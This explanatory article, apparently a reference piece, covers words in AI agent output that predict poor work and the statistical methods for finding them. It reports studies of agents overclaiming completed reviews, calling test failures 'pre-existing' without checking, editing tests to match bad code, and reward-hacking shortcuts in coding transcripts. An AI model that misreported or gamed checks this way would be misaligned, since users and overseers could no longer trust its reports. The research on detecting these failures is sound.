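# Words and phrases in AI model output that predict poor work

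## What a verbal tell is, and why models have favourite words

A verbal tell is a word or phrase whose presence in a language model's output changes the probability that a nearby action is of low quality. Verbal tells matter most for agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, edit code and run commands, often for long stretches with nobody checking each step. Users notice that agents repeat some phrases, and some users suspect that particular phrases recur when the work is going badly.

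In a typical case, a programmer asks a coding agent for a new feature. The agent edits the code and runs the project's tests, and one fails. The agent writes that the failure is "pre-existing", meaning it was there before the agent's edits, and stops. *Agent Scope Evasion*, a Knowledge Space reference page on the habit, summarises a GitHub complaint reporting 173 instances of this and related wording in 17 days.

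An agent that calls a test failure "pre-existing" may well be right. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project where agents kept reusing one fake user account for their tests. Each session added whatever its own test needed, until five tests relied on the account for five different things. Tests then failed every time, for reasons unrelated to the change being made. An agent would be right to call one of those failures pre-existing, but another agent might write the same words without having checked, or after causing the failure. A programmer can often check a single case by running the test on the old version of the code. Judging whether the phrase is a tell requires comparing how often poor work occurs with and without it over many sessions.

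### The parts of a session, and three kinds of poor work

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, settings and memory. Claude Code, for example, is Anthropic's harness for its Claude models. In spring 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. The API, through which other programs call the same models, was unaffected. The software developer Willison (2026) highlighted one of the changes, which was meant to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. This matters when studying an agent's phrasing, because both the wording and the quality of the work can change while the model stays the same.

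A transcript is the full record of a session, including messages, tool calls and tool results. It can also include reasoning text, also called chain of thought, which a model writes while working towards an answer. Some products hide this text from the user. The final report is the closing message in which the agent describes what it did. Users can look for phrases in the final report, but they need access to the transcript to look for them in hidden reasoning text.

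"Poor work" here covers three behaviours.

- **Corner-cutting** is taking an easier action that does not do what the user asked. DoltHub's *Claude Code Gotchas* (2025), a list of failures from a month of use at a database company, includes changing a test to match bad code when that is much easier than fixing the code.
- **Overclaiming** is reporting work or results that the agent's own transcript contradicts or does not support. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, describes an agent that runs the cheap checks, takes a screenshot and writes its summary as soon as "the appearance of finishing is defensible".
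- **Giving up** is stopping, deferring or handing back work that the agent could have continued. It comes first on DoltHub's list.

One action can fall under two of these. The agent that blames a "pre-existing" failure has given up if it could have fixed the test as part of its task. It has also overclaimed if nothing in its transcript shows when the failure began.

### Style markers are a different thing

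Most writing about language models' favourite words concerns authorship. The famous example is "delve", which is a style marker, a word that suggests a model wrote the text. People find style markers by comparing model text with human text, but to find a verbal tell they have to compare a model's poor work with its good work.

The two comparisons can give completely different results. ChatGPT might use "delve" far more than people do but equally often in its right and wrong answers, in which case the word would not help predict quality. Programmers say "pre-existing" every day, so it is nearly useless as a sign of machine authorship, but it could still be a good tell of poor work.

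Tools for spotting style markers are easy to build. *LLM cliché highlighter* (Willison, 2026) presents a small program that flags ten common patterns, such as chains of "no X, no Y". But a flagged sentence may be accurate, and style markers are weak evidence even of authorship. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research in which words that ChatGPT overuses became more common in conversational podcasts after its release, probably because people had picked them up.

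A verbal tic can be a very poor sign of a mistake, and the best measurement of this comes from *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a reference collection of human writing. A Claude model labelled 307 of these uses in context, and the researchers had the labels audited. Only four (1.3%) were defective, for instance because the sentence denied something true or attributed a view to someone who had not expressed it. Another 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, and the rest served a purpose in context. The labels judge only the sentence, not the whole answer around it, so the construction could still be linked to weak answers.

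### Why models overuse particular words

A chat model is usually trained in several stages, any of which could give it a favourite word. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It then learns from example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, preference training, people or an automatic scorer compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

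Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, made the first systematic attempt to work out why ChatGPT overuses certain words. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024. They listed the 50 words with the largest jumps, leaving out any with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. A word stayed on the list only if ChatGPT used it significantly more than the human authors had.

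Twenty-one "focal words" remained: delve, delves, delved, delving, showcases, showcasing, underscore, underscores, underscoring, surpasses, surpassing, intricate, intricacies, boasts, comprehending, garnered, emphasizing, realm, groundbreaking, advancements and aligns. The list counts inflected forms separately, so it contains about 14 different words. "Delves" rose the most, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

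Ordinary training text seems a poor explanation for models' favourite words. ChatGPT wrote "delves" about 183 times per million words in its abstracts, but the word appeared at most about three times per million in the preprint abstracts, news text, PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia pages that Juzek and Ward checked. The gap doesn't hold for every word, since "surpasses" was more common in the preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's. Juzek and Ward also found no sign that the words came from a regional variety of English, a popular theory at the time.

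Their preferred hypothesis is that models get their favourite words from the preferences of the people who compare answers for RLHF. These raters often work fast and for little money. If they even slightly prefer answers with certain words, perhaps because they treat those words as a quick sign of quality, training could amplify that preference into a habit.

The 2024 paper offers only weak support for this. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with fine-tuning and RLHF and one without. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable than human ones to the first version, but not to the second. That fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning or RLHF made the difference, or whether the focal words mattered more than other typical features of ChatGPT's prose. They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without focal words.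 The readers showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, probably because many had already heard about the word.

A follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 to find words that the tuned version uses more often. "Nuanced" rose most, by more than 8,000%. Juzek and Ward then built 30 pairs of abstracts of matched length, one with many of these words and one with few, and recruited 400 raters, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies hire. After they excluded careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, significantly more than chance on a simple test (p < 0.01).

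This result is tentative. The simple test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated many pairs. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but the significance it reports there is for a preference rate above zero, when chance is 50%. Measured against 50%, the same figures put the preference only about 1.5 standard errors from chance. For pairs with "nuanced", raters chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward had also removed every abstract that contained one of the 21 focal words, to avoid the backlash against "delve". The experiment is therefore evidence that raters can have slight preferences for words of this type, but not direct evidence about "delve" or the other twenty.

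Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions from this work than it supports. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the "not X, but Y" habit in English, though it acknowledges that this claim extrapolates from a study of single words and that its own measurements cannot establish the cause.

Evidence from open models points to a stage before preference training. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 simple prompts. Told to pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, which let Parikh see when such shared choices appear. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, supervised fine-tuning moved answers the most towards those of other models, and preference training changed little. The model answered "serendipity" in none of 199 tries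 before fine-tuning and in 27 of 198 afterwards. Preference training then made the word rarer. One-word answers are very different from prose, so this doesn't refute Juzek and Ward, but it counts against treating RLHF as the default explanation.

The two stages can also reinforce the same habit. Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families they examined, and rose again after preference training in the two families where they could check. Three of the five automatic scorers they tested usually gave the original "not X, but Y" a higher score than a reordered version, even where the context didn't need the contrast.

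The clearest traced case is ChatGPT's use of "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributed the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

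A reward can give a model a favourite word, and it is fairly certain that this is the cause here. It is much less certain how much of the older vocabulary came from human raters, and I shouldn't base a guess on the 52.4% figure.

### What a phrase has to show before it counts as a tell

Mentions of goblins became common in model output because a reward for playfulness happened to favour them. That cause is unrelated to whether the model did its job, so a phrase can be frequent, distinctive and irritating without predicting the quality of the work. Anyone who calls a phrase a tell is making three claims.

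The first claim is that the phrase is more frequent near bad actions than near good ones. Testing this requires the base rate, which is how often the bad action occurs overall. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent gives up in 100 of 1,000 sessions, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that "pre-existing" appears in 30 of those 100 sessions (30%) and in 90 of the other 900 (10%). The agent then gives up in 30 of the 120 sessions that contain the phrase, or 25%. That is two and a half times the base rate, so the phrase helps predict giving up, but the agent still doesn't give up in three out of four sessions that contain it.

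The second claim is that the phrase adds information beyond the difficulty of the task. Hard tasks produce both more failures and more talk about failures. Suppose that in 500 hard sessions the phrase appears 40% of the time and the agent gives up 40% of the time, that in 500 easy sessions both figures are 10%, and that the phrase and giving up are unrelated within each group. When the groups are pooled, the agent gives up in 34% of sessions with the phrase and 22% of sessions without it. Anyone who already knew which tasks were hard would learn nothing from the phrase, even though it looks like a tell in the pooled data. The remedy is to compare sessions of similar difficulty, ideally repeated attempts at the same task.

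The third claim is that the pattern holds on new data. If someone tests 1,000 worthless phrases at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 should pass by luck, so a phrase found in one set of sessions must be tested on another. A later model is a harder test than new sessions from the same model, because vocabulary changes quickly. When Juzek and Ward repeated their abstract-writing exercise with GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, and "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365.

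## Deciding which actions count as low quality

Testing whether "pre-existing" predicts poor work requires knowing in which sessions agents wrote it and in which sessions they did poor work. A text search finds the first group in seconds. For the second, someone has to judge whether the work in each session was poor, and that judgment is the session's label. Badly chosen labels can make a useless phrase look like an excellent predictor.

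### When the phrase is part of the label

The most serious error is circularity, which here means using the phrase being tested to decide the label. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a researcher wants to know whether "successfully" predicts false success, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows that it isn't. The agent failed in 300 of 1,000 sessions. The researcher labels a session a false success if the agent failed and its final report contains "successfully". The word appears in 400 sessions, and 120 of those are failures, so the researcher counts 120 false successes. The word seems to appear in every false success, but only because the other 600 sessions could not receive the label.

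This result was inevitable, because the researcher never looked for false successes that were worded differently. A colleague then reads all 300 failed sessions and marks every final report that claims completion, however the agent phrased it. The colleague finds 200 false successes, only 80 of which contain "successfully". In the other 40 failures with the word, the agent had written something like "I successfully installed the library, but the import still fails". False success therefore occurs in 80 of the 400 sessions with the word and 120 of the 600 without it. Both rates are 20%, so the word does not predict false success.

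Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, labelled some failures partly by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and ran several checks to see whether this circularity had distorted the results. Circularity can also arise when a person or a model assigns labels by reading final reports, since a reader who already distrusts a phrase may mark down the sessions that contain it.

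The safest labels come from evidence that the agent's wording can't affect. Researchers mostly draw on the final state of the environment, tool records, pushback from developers, and the agent's later admissions.

### The final state of the environment

On many benchmarks, a program inspects the environment after the agent stops. It might run tests on the agent's code, or check a shop's database for the refund the customer requested. The result does not depend on what the agent wrote in its messages.

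But an agent can reach the right final state by cutting corners. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 coding transcripts, 268 of which contain shortcuts that raise a score without doing the task. In one, an agent copies the correct answers into the predictions of the machine-learning model it is working on. A model wrote these transcripts and engineers checked them, so they aren't evidence of how common such shortcuts are. Advani cites an analysis by Cao and colleagues in which 27–78% of the successes on a customer-service benchmark broke a procedural rule, for instance by skipping a required check.

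Having a model read the transcripts for shortcuts only partly solves this. The best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested in early 2026 scored 63% on their detection measure when it saw several transcripts side by side, and 45% when it saw them one at a time.

Judging work by its final state can also make careful work look poor. An agent may work carefully on a task that is too hard for it and report honestly that it failed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, allows for this by not counting an agent's final report as false merely because its product later fails a hidden test. If researchers treat every failure as poor work, any word that agents use on hard tasks will seem to predict poor work.

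### Tool records and OverclaimBench

Tool records allow a more direct check of whether the agent did what it reported. *AgentSWE* compared final reports with the recorded actions and the feedback each agent had received. It found nine unsupported reports, and in all of them the agent claimed the work was complete. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never been run in its final form.

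*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a benchmark released in September 2026. It focuses on agents' claims to have opened the files they were reviewing, which can be checked against tool records. Three of its five scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 backlog documents. The agent must write a one-page brief and state how it scoped its review. Each scenario contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response is switched off.

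The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. One model refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers confirmed that each scenario's files fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model, so lack of room can't explain why those models left files unread.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened, or "touched", if a tool's output included at least one line found in that file and no other in the scenario. A file name or a command wasn't enough. One agent compiled all 221 files of the payments service, but 85 still counted as untouched because compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

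This rule is very generous, since an agent that sees one unique line of a 500-line file gets credit for the whole file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. An incomplete label is therefore hard to dispute. Even so, 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%) were incomplete.

A targeted search that skips some files can be a sensible way to review a large project, but it becomes a problem when the user doesn't know that files were skipped. Smyth and colleagues therefore sorted the incomplete runs by what the agent told the user. In an explicit overclaim, the agent falsely claims a complete review. In an omission, it makes no such claim but doesn't disclose the gap. In an admission, it discloses that it didn't cover everything.

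| Type of run | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All files touched | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

The paper counts both explicit overclaims and omissions as misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. The rate varies between models but is above half for every one of them. These rates aren't estimates for ordinary work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour.

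Runs with a false claim of full review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for complete runs, so the false claims hid real failures. But this comparison is between agents that skipped files and agents that didn't, so it doesn't show that the claim itself is a warning sign. The paper's counts add up to a 57.5% miss rate for incomplete runs of all types, almost the same as for runs with a false claim. For someone who already knows that an agent skipped files, the false claim adds almost no information about how many defects the agent missed.

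The agents that honestly disclosed a gap missed the most defects, at least partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. But this result also shows that whether a phrase predicts poor work depends on how poor work is labeled. A sentence like "I did not open the remaining files" would be a warning sign if the label were missed defects, but a good sign if the label were misleading reports.

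#### Which phrases could OverclaimBench test?

The label for incomplete reading comes entirely from tool output, so it is fair to test phrases against it. A judge model then sorts the incomplete runs into overclaim, omission and admission by reading the agent's final report alongside a list of the untouched files. The judge was consistent when it classified each run eight times, giving the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. But testing "I read all the files" against the overclaim label would still be circular, because the judge chooses that label based on sentences like that.

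Testing whether claims of full review predict unread files requires knowing how often agents make them in complete runs. The published counts don't include this, because the judge never classified the claims in those runs. Agents made the claim in 52.8% of incomplete runs. If the rate in complete runs were the same, the claim would not help predict unread files, and if it were higher, the claim would be a sign of good work. A higher rate is quite possible, since agents claim full coverage in four of the five complete runs the paper quotes, though the researchers chose those examples for clarity. In the release scenario, one agent correctly wrote "I covered all 221 files", while another wrote "I read all 221 modules" after touching 175.

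Omissions are harder to find by searching for phrases, because there is no false sentence to match. The agent that compiled 221 files reported truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled" them, and left the reader to assume that it had also read them. Searching for reports without a caveat doesn't help much either, because an agent that did read everything has no gap to disclose. Omissions make up about a third of the misleading runs, and even a perfect detector of false claims would miss them.

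In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times. They required the agent to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents (helper agents it starts itself) in half of the runs and prohibited this in the other half. Requiring subagents cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Among incomplete reviews, the share with explicit overclaims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8% because the share of omissions more than doubled. Anyone who counted only false claims would have wrongly concluded that the remaining reports had become more honest.

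#### What tool records can't show

Tool records show that text reached the model, but not whether the model checked it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. In some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step in corrected form, apparently without noticing the change. It also reported checking the argument line by line. The records can't disprove this claim because they show only that the model opened the file.

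Records can also be incomplete. The programs in OverclaimBench store the work of subagents in different ways, and the researchers had to gather those records before measuring anything. Without them, an agent that had delegated its reading would have seemed to be lying when it said the reading was done.

### Pushback from developers

Everyday sessions rarely come with a program that checks the result, and many logs lack full tool records, but they do contain the developer's messages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) uses developers' objections as its evidence of poor work. The study covers 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. A model read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer pushed back. In one episode,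 the agent reports that all ten parts of a task are in place, and the developer replies with a database error about a missing column.

The model extracted 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it checked whether the quoted evidence supported each one and discarded 46%, leaving 16,118. About 42% of the discarded episodes reflected the model's own standard of good behaviour, usually because it had flagged something the developer hadn't objected to. The other 58% depended on facts outside the log. In the largest group, 36% of all discarded episodes, the model had flagged the agent for not doing something it might have done out of view, since many coding tools don't show edits and commands in the chat.

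The filter seems to have been useful. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the episodes it kept to be genuine. When Tang and colleagues removed the detailed grounds for rejection from its instructions, it kept more episodes, but 27 of the 30 extra ones they checked were false alarms.

A discarded episode may still have been real, and this matters most for overclaiming. An agent that reports updating a file it never touched is clearly overclaiming, but a reader can't prove it from a chat log without tool records.

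Inaccurate self-reporting appears in 22.58% of the retained episodes. These episodes are problems that developers complained about, so the figure isn't the share of sessions in which agents misreported their work. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. When Tang and colleagues analyse code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth isn't statistically significant in either group. Inaccurate self-reporting is more common in command-line sessions, which make up more of the later data, and this could explain part of the rise.

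Developers can object only to what they notice. In one OverclaimBench run, the agent touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all. A developer who believed this would have had no reason to complain, and the session would have counted as good. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the source of about a quarter of Tang's sessions, reports that developers typically catch errors only when they inspect the output. Some developers also fix small problems themselves without mentioning them. Stanford AIMS Lab's scored version of the *SWE-chat* data nevertheless marks an answer as accepted whenever the developer's next message doesn't push back.

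Developers can also push back when the agent has done nothing wrong. Baumann and colleagues found pushback after nearly half of all prompts, yet a judge model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Much of the pushback must be ordinary steering, including from developers who have changed their minds.

Using developer pushback to label poor work also risks circularity, because the phrase itself may affect whether the developer objects. A developer who has seen many false claims that a failure is "pre-existing" may automatically challenge the next one. The phrase would then predict pushback even if the agent were right. A confident final report could instead discourage the developer from checking, which would make confident phrases look safer than they are.

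### The agent's own admission

When a developer challenges a claim, the agent sometimes admits it was wrong. The admission identifies the disputed claim more precisely than a general complaint does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used such admissions to collect false reports from SWE-chat.

Models also concede when they were right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment on ten models in which asking "are you sure?" changed the model's answer 46% of the time. A concession is a good reason to check the records, but it isn't proof of an error. The records don't always settle the matter either, and Yang and colleagues couldn't resolve 56 of their 395 conceded claims. Admissions that an agent volunteers in its final report seem more trustworthy. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports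 that admitted failure or partial completion, though that is a small sample.

Labels based on concessions also make it easy to search the wrong text. After a challenge, an agent may write "you're right, I should have checked". In a search of the whole session, such words will predict the label extremely well because the label is based on them. Only the text before the challenge can contain words that are useful for predicting poor work.

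Two reasonable labels can give very different base rates on the same data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, used judge models to look for agents overselling their success in real sessions. Baumann and colleagues report that it found this in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims in a sample of SWE-chat reports against the records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. That rate is about twenty times as high, so a phrase could predict unfaithful claims with high precision but overselling with very low precision.

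Giving up is harder to label than overclaiming, because the final state can show that a task is unfinished and tool records can show when the agent stopped, but neither shows whether it could have gone further. The most direct test is to tell the agent to continue without giving it new information or help. If it then finishes the task, it had given up.

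## Finding candidate words in a collection of transcripts

Once every case is labeled good or bad, finding words and phrases that might predict poor work is mostly counting. A researcher decides how much text makes up one case, removes everything the agent didn't write, splits the rest into words and short phrases, and compares how often each appears in the bad cases and in the good ones. Any word or phrase found this way is only a candidate until it passes a test on sessions that weren't used in the search.

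### Preparing the text

A case can be a turn (a single message from the agent), a whole session or a final report. Whole sessions are hard to compare because their lengths vary. If an agent has a 1% chance of writing a phrase in each turn, the phrase will appear in about 10% of ten-turn sessions and 63% of hundred-turn sessions. Long sessions probably go wrong more often too, and if they do, almost any phrase will seem to predict poor work.

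Final reports mostly avoid this problem, but they are written after the work is over, so they can't be used to find phrases that could warn of a bad action in advance. Turns are better for that, as long as the label identifies which turn was bad. A failed test at the end of a session doesn't provide that information.

The next step is to remove the user's messages, the harness's instructions, the tool results, and anything the agent quotes from them. If a user asks whether a failure is "pre-existing", the agent will probably repeat the word whether or not it is working well.

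Tool results are a bigger problem because they can reveal the outcome. Advani found that a detector of false success worked almost as well on the transcript without the agent's final message as on that message alone, and noted that tool results carried part of the signal. Tool results are therefore useful for detection, but a database error message is not the agent's wording. Code is harder to classify because it can contain the agent's own words, in comments such as "simplified for now". It makes sense to keep comments but count them separately from messages.

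The researcher then puts the text in lower case and splits it into words and n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Single words aren't enough, because "fixed" and "not fixed" mean opposite things. Two routine clean-up steps can also do damage here:

- **Merging word forms.** Many programs reduce "passed" and "pass" to one form. But "the tests passed" reports something that happened, while "the tests should pass" is a guess.
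- **Deleting stop words.** These are very common words such as "the" and "of", but many standard lists also include "not" and "should". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, a paper on finding the words that distinguish two groups of speakers, point out that a stop list would delete "her" from speeches about abortion, where it almost certainly has political content.

### Phrases collected from incidents

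The simplest way to find candidates is to write down what agents said when something went wrong. "Pre-existing" became a candidate this way, through user complaints. Advani's hand-written patterns for false success in customer service are similar and include "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" and "good to go".

Collecting phrases from a list of incidents takes little work, and it may be the only option when a failure is so rare that there are too few cases to count. But every incident is a bad case, so you can't tell from the list how often the same phrases appear in good work. The list also contains only phrases that somebody noticed. One of the classifiers that Advani trained made some use of "let me" and "I have", which few people would write down after an incident.

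Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TrigReason*, combined machine counting with human judgment. Their system lets a small model work through a problem and brings in a larger one when the small one seems stuck, so they needed a list of phrases that signal hesitation. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected 960 reasoning traces (records of a model's reasoning text) from two small models working on AIME24, a set of 30 high-school competition problems in mathematics.
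2. They had a larger model mark the steps in which the small model hesitated or stalled.
3. They counted n-grams to get a list of frequent phrases.
4. They went through that list by hand and kept only the phrases that consistently conveyed hesitation in context.

The candidates include "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "alternatively", "not sure", "let me reconsider" and "I think I made a mistake". A simple pattern match that ignores capitalization finds these words and phrases in new text.

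Counting can find phrases nobody would have thought of, and checking by hand removes those that are frequent for uninteresting reasons. But Zhao and colleagues chose the phrases for their meaning and did not compare right answers with wrong ones when building the list. It is therefore a list of hesitation words, which may or may not predict mistakes.

### Relative accuracy per word

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, used the labels to choose the words. They gave two models thousands of questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard questions from many subjects. For each word in the reasoning text, they calculated a relative accuracy by dividing the accuracy of the responses containing that word by the average accuracy for that model and benchmark. If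 a model gets 70% of all questions right but only 35% of those where it wrote a certain word, that word's relative accuracy is 0.5. Words such as "guess" and "stuck" had relative accuracies well below 1.

The method is easy to understand but unreliable for rare words, so the researchers kept only words that appeared in at least 300 responses for each model and benchmark. This threshold helps less when the models get few answers right. They got about 70% of Omni-MATH right, so a harmless word in 300 responses should score within about 0.07 of 1. On HLE they got only about 9% right, so 300 responses contain around 27 correct answers and the margin grows to about 0.36. A harmless word could easily score 0.7 there by luck. The paper also requires a word to score low for both models on both benchmarks, which makes such accidents much less likely.

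Relative accuracy still depends partly on the topic of the question. The words with the highest relative accuracy included "solve", "equation" and "coefficient", which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues call an artefact, because both models did better than average on the mathematics questions in HLE. The word "coefficient" shows that the question was about mathematics, but using it doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

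The same thing may have happened with some of the low-scoring words. The 25 that the researchers used for prediction include "positions" and "four", neither of which expresses doubt. Both are probably common in discrete mathematics, which was the weakest area of Omni-MATH for both models. Length could also matter, because accuracy on Omni-MATH fell as the reasoning got longer, and a long response is more likely to contain any given word.

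### Smoothed log-odds

Relative accuracy depends only on whether a word appears in a response. A researcher can also count every use and check whether the word makes up a larger share of the bad text than of the good text, but the obvious ways to compare the shares give strange results.

Simple ways of ranking words can favor words whose use differs between two groups only by chance, as Monroe and colleagues showed with speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. They first ranked words by the difference between each word's share of one party's speech and its share of the other's. Words such as "to", "the" and "and" dominated the lists, because they are so common that their shares can differ noticeably by chance. Ranking words by the ratio of the two parties' odds instead favored rare words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese", because a word that appears only a few times can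 easily come from one side alone.

Their remedy first adds some imaginary text, known as a prior, to each side, which pulls extreme results for rare words towards "no difference". It then divides the difference between the sides by the uncertainty in that difference.

For text from agents, let b be the number of times a word appears in the bad turns and B the total number of words in those turns. Let g and G be the same counts for the good turns. The prior adds A words to each side, of which a are the word in question. The difference in log-odds is

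difference = ln[(b + a) / (B + A − b − a)] − ln[(g + a) / (G + A − g − a)]

Each bracket is the odds of the word, meaning its uses divided by the uses of all other words. Taking logarithms makes the scale symmetrical, so a word that is twice as common in bad turns gets about the same score as one that is twice as common in good turns, with the opposite sign. The variance of the difference, and the z-score that measures how many standard errors it is from zero, are approximately

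variance = 1/(b + a) + 1/(g + a)

z = difference / √variance

In an invented example, agents use "workaround" 40 times in 10,000 words of bad turns and 60 times in 60,000 words of good turns. The prior has 1,000 words, one of which is "workaround". The difference in log-odds is ln(41/10,959) − ln(61/60,939), or about 1.32, so the odds of the word are about 3.7 times as high in bad turns. The variance is 1/41 + 1/61, or about 0.041, and its square root is about 0.202. Dividing 1.32 by 0.202 gives a z-score of about 6.5.

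The next table adds two more invented words to the same collection. The prior contains 50 uses of "the" and 0.05 uses of "tarball", to reflect how common each word is in general (the counts in a prior don't have to be whole numbers).

| Word | Uses in bad turns | Uses in good turns | Difference in share (percentage points) | Difference in log-odds | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
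| the | 540 | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| workaround | 40 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 6.5 |
| tarball | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 6.11 | 1.4 |

"The" has the largest difference in share, and "tarball" has by far the largest difference in log-odds. But only "workaround" has a z-score that would be surprising if the word were unrelated to the quality of the work.

The prior should reflect how often agents normally use each word, which a researcher can estimate from the whole collection or from other transcripts by the same model. Monroe and colleagues based theirs on Senate speeches across many topics. With this prior, words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" among the 20 most Republican words. With a larger prior, a word needs more evidence to stand out.

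The z-score can overstate the evidence from transcripts because its formula treats every use of a word as an independent event. An agent that writes "workaround" once is likely to write it again in the same session. If every session that contains the word contains it four times, there is only a quarter as much independent evidence, and the z-score should be about 3.3 instead of 6.5. Counting each word at most once per session avoids most of this problem. Another option is to draw whole sessions at random from the collection, allowing repeats, and see how much the result changes between draws.

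### A linear classifier on TF-IDF features

Log-odds and relative accuracy measure each word separately, but a classifier learns from many words at once and can detect a pattern even when hundreds of phrases each contribute only a little to it.

It first has to turn each document into numbers, and a standard way to do this is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". A document here could be a session, a turn or a final report. The TF-IDF value of a word in a document is its share of the document's words, multiplied by

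ln(number of documents / number of documents that contain the word)

The second factor gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. If "file" appears in 900 of 1,000 final reports, its factor is about 0.11. If "pre-existing" appears in 50, its factor is about 3.0, so one use of it counts about 28 times as much as one use of "file". A high value means only that the word is distinctive of that document. Any link between the word and quality comes from the labels used to train the classifier.

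Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier for this job, learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. To classify a new document, it multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by that word's weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score s, and converts s into a probability of poor work with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Words with large positive weights raise that probability, so they are candidates.

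Advani used up to 30,000 one- and two-word phrases that each appeared in at least two transcripts. Advani's version of TF-IDF gives less credit for each repetition of a phrase, so "successfully" written ten times doesn't count ten times as much as it does written once. Advani also gave extra weight to the rarer class in training, because otherwise a classifier can do well by labeling almost every transcript good.

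A small weight in a classifier doesn't show that a phrase is a poor predictor on its own. "Has been" and "been processed", for example, often appear together, and training can split the weight between them in many ways. It therefore makes sense to use a classifier to measure how well the wording as a whole predicts poor work, and log-odds to find which words predict it.

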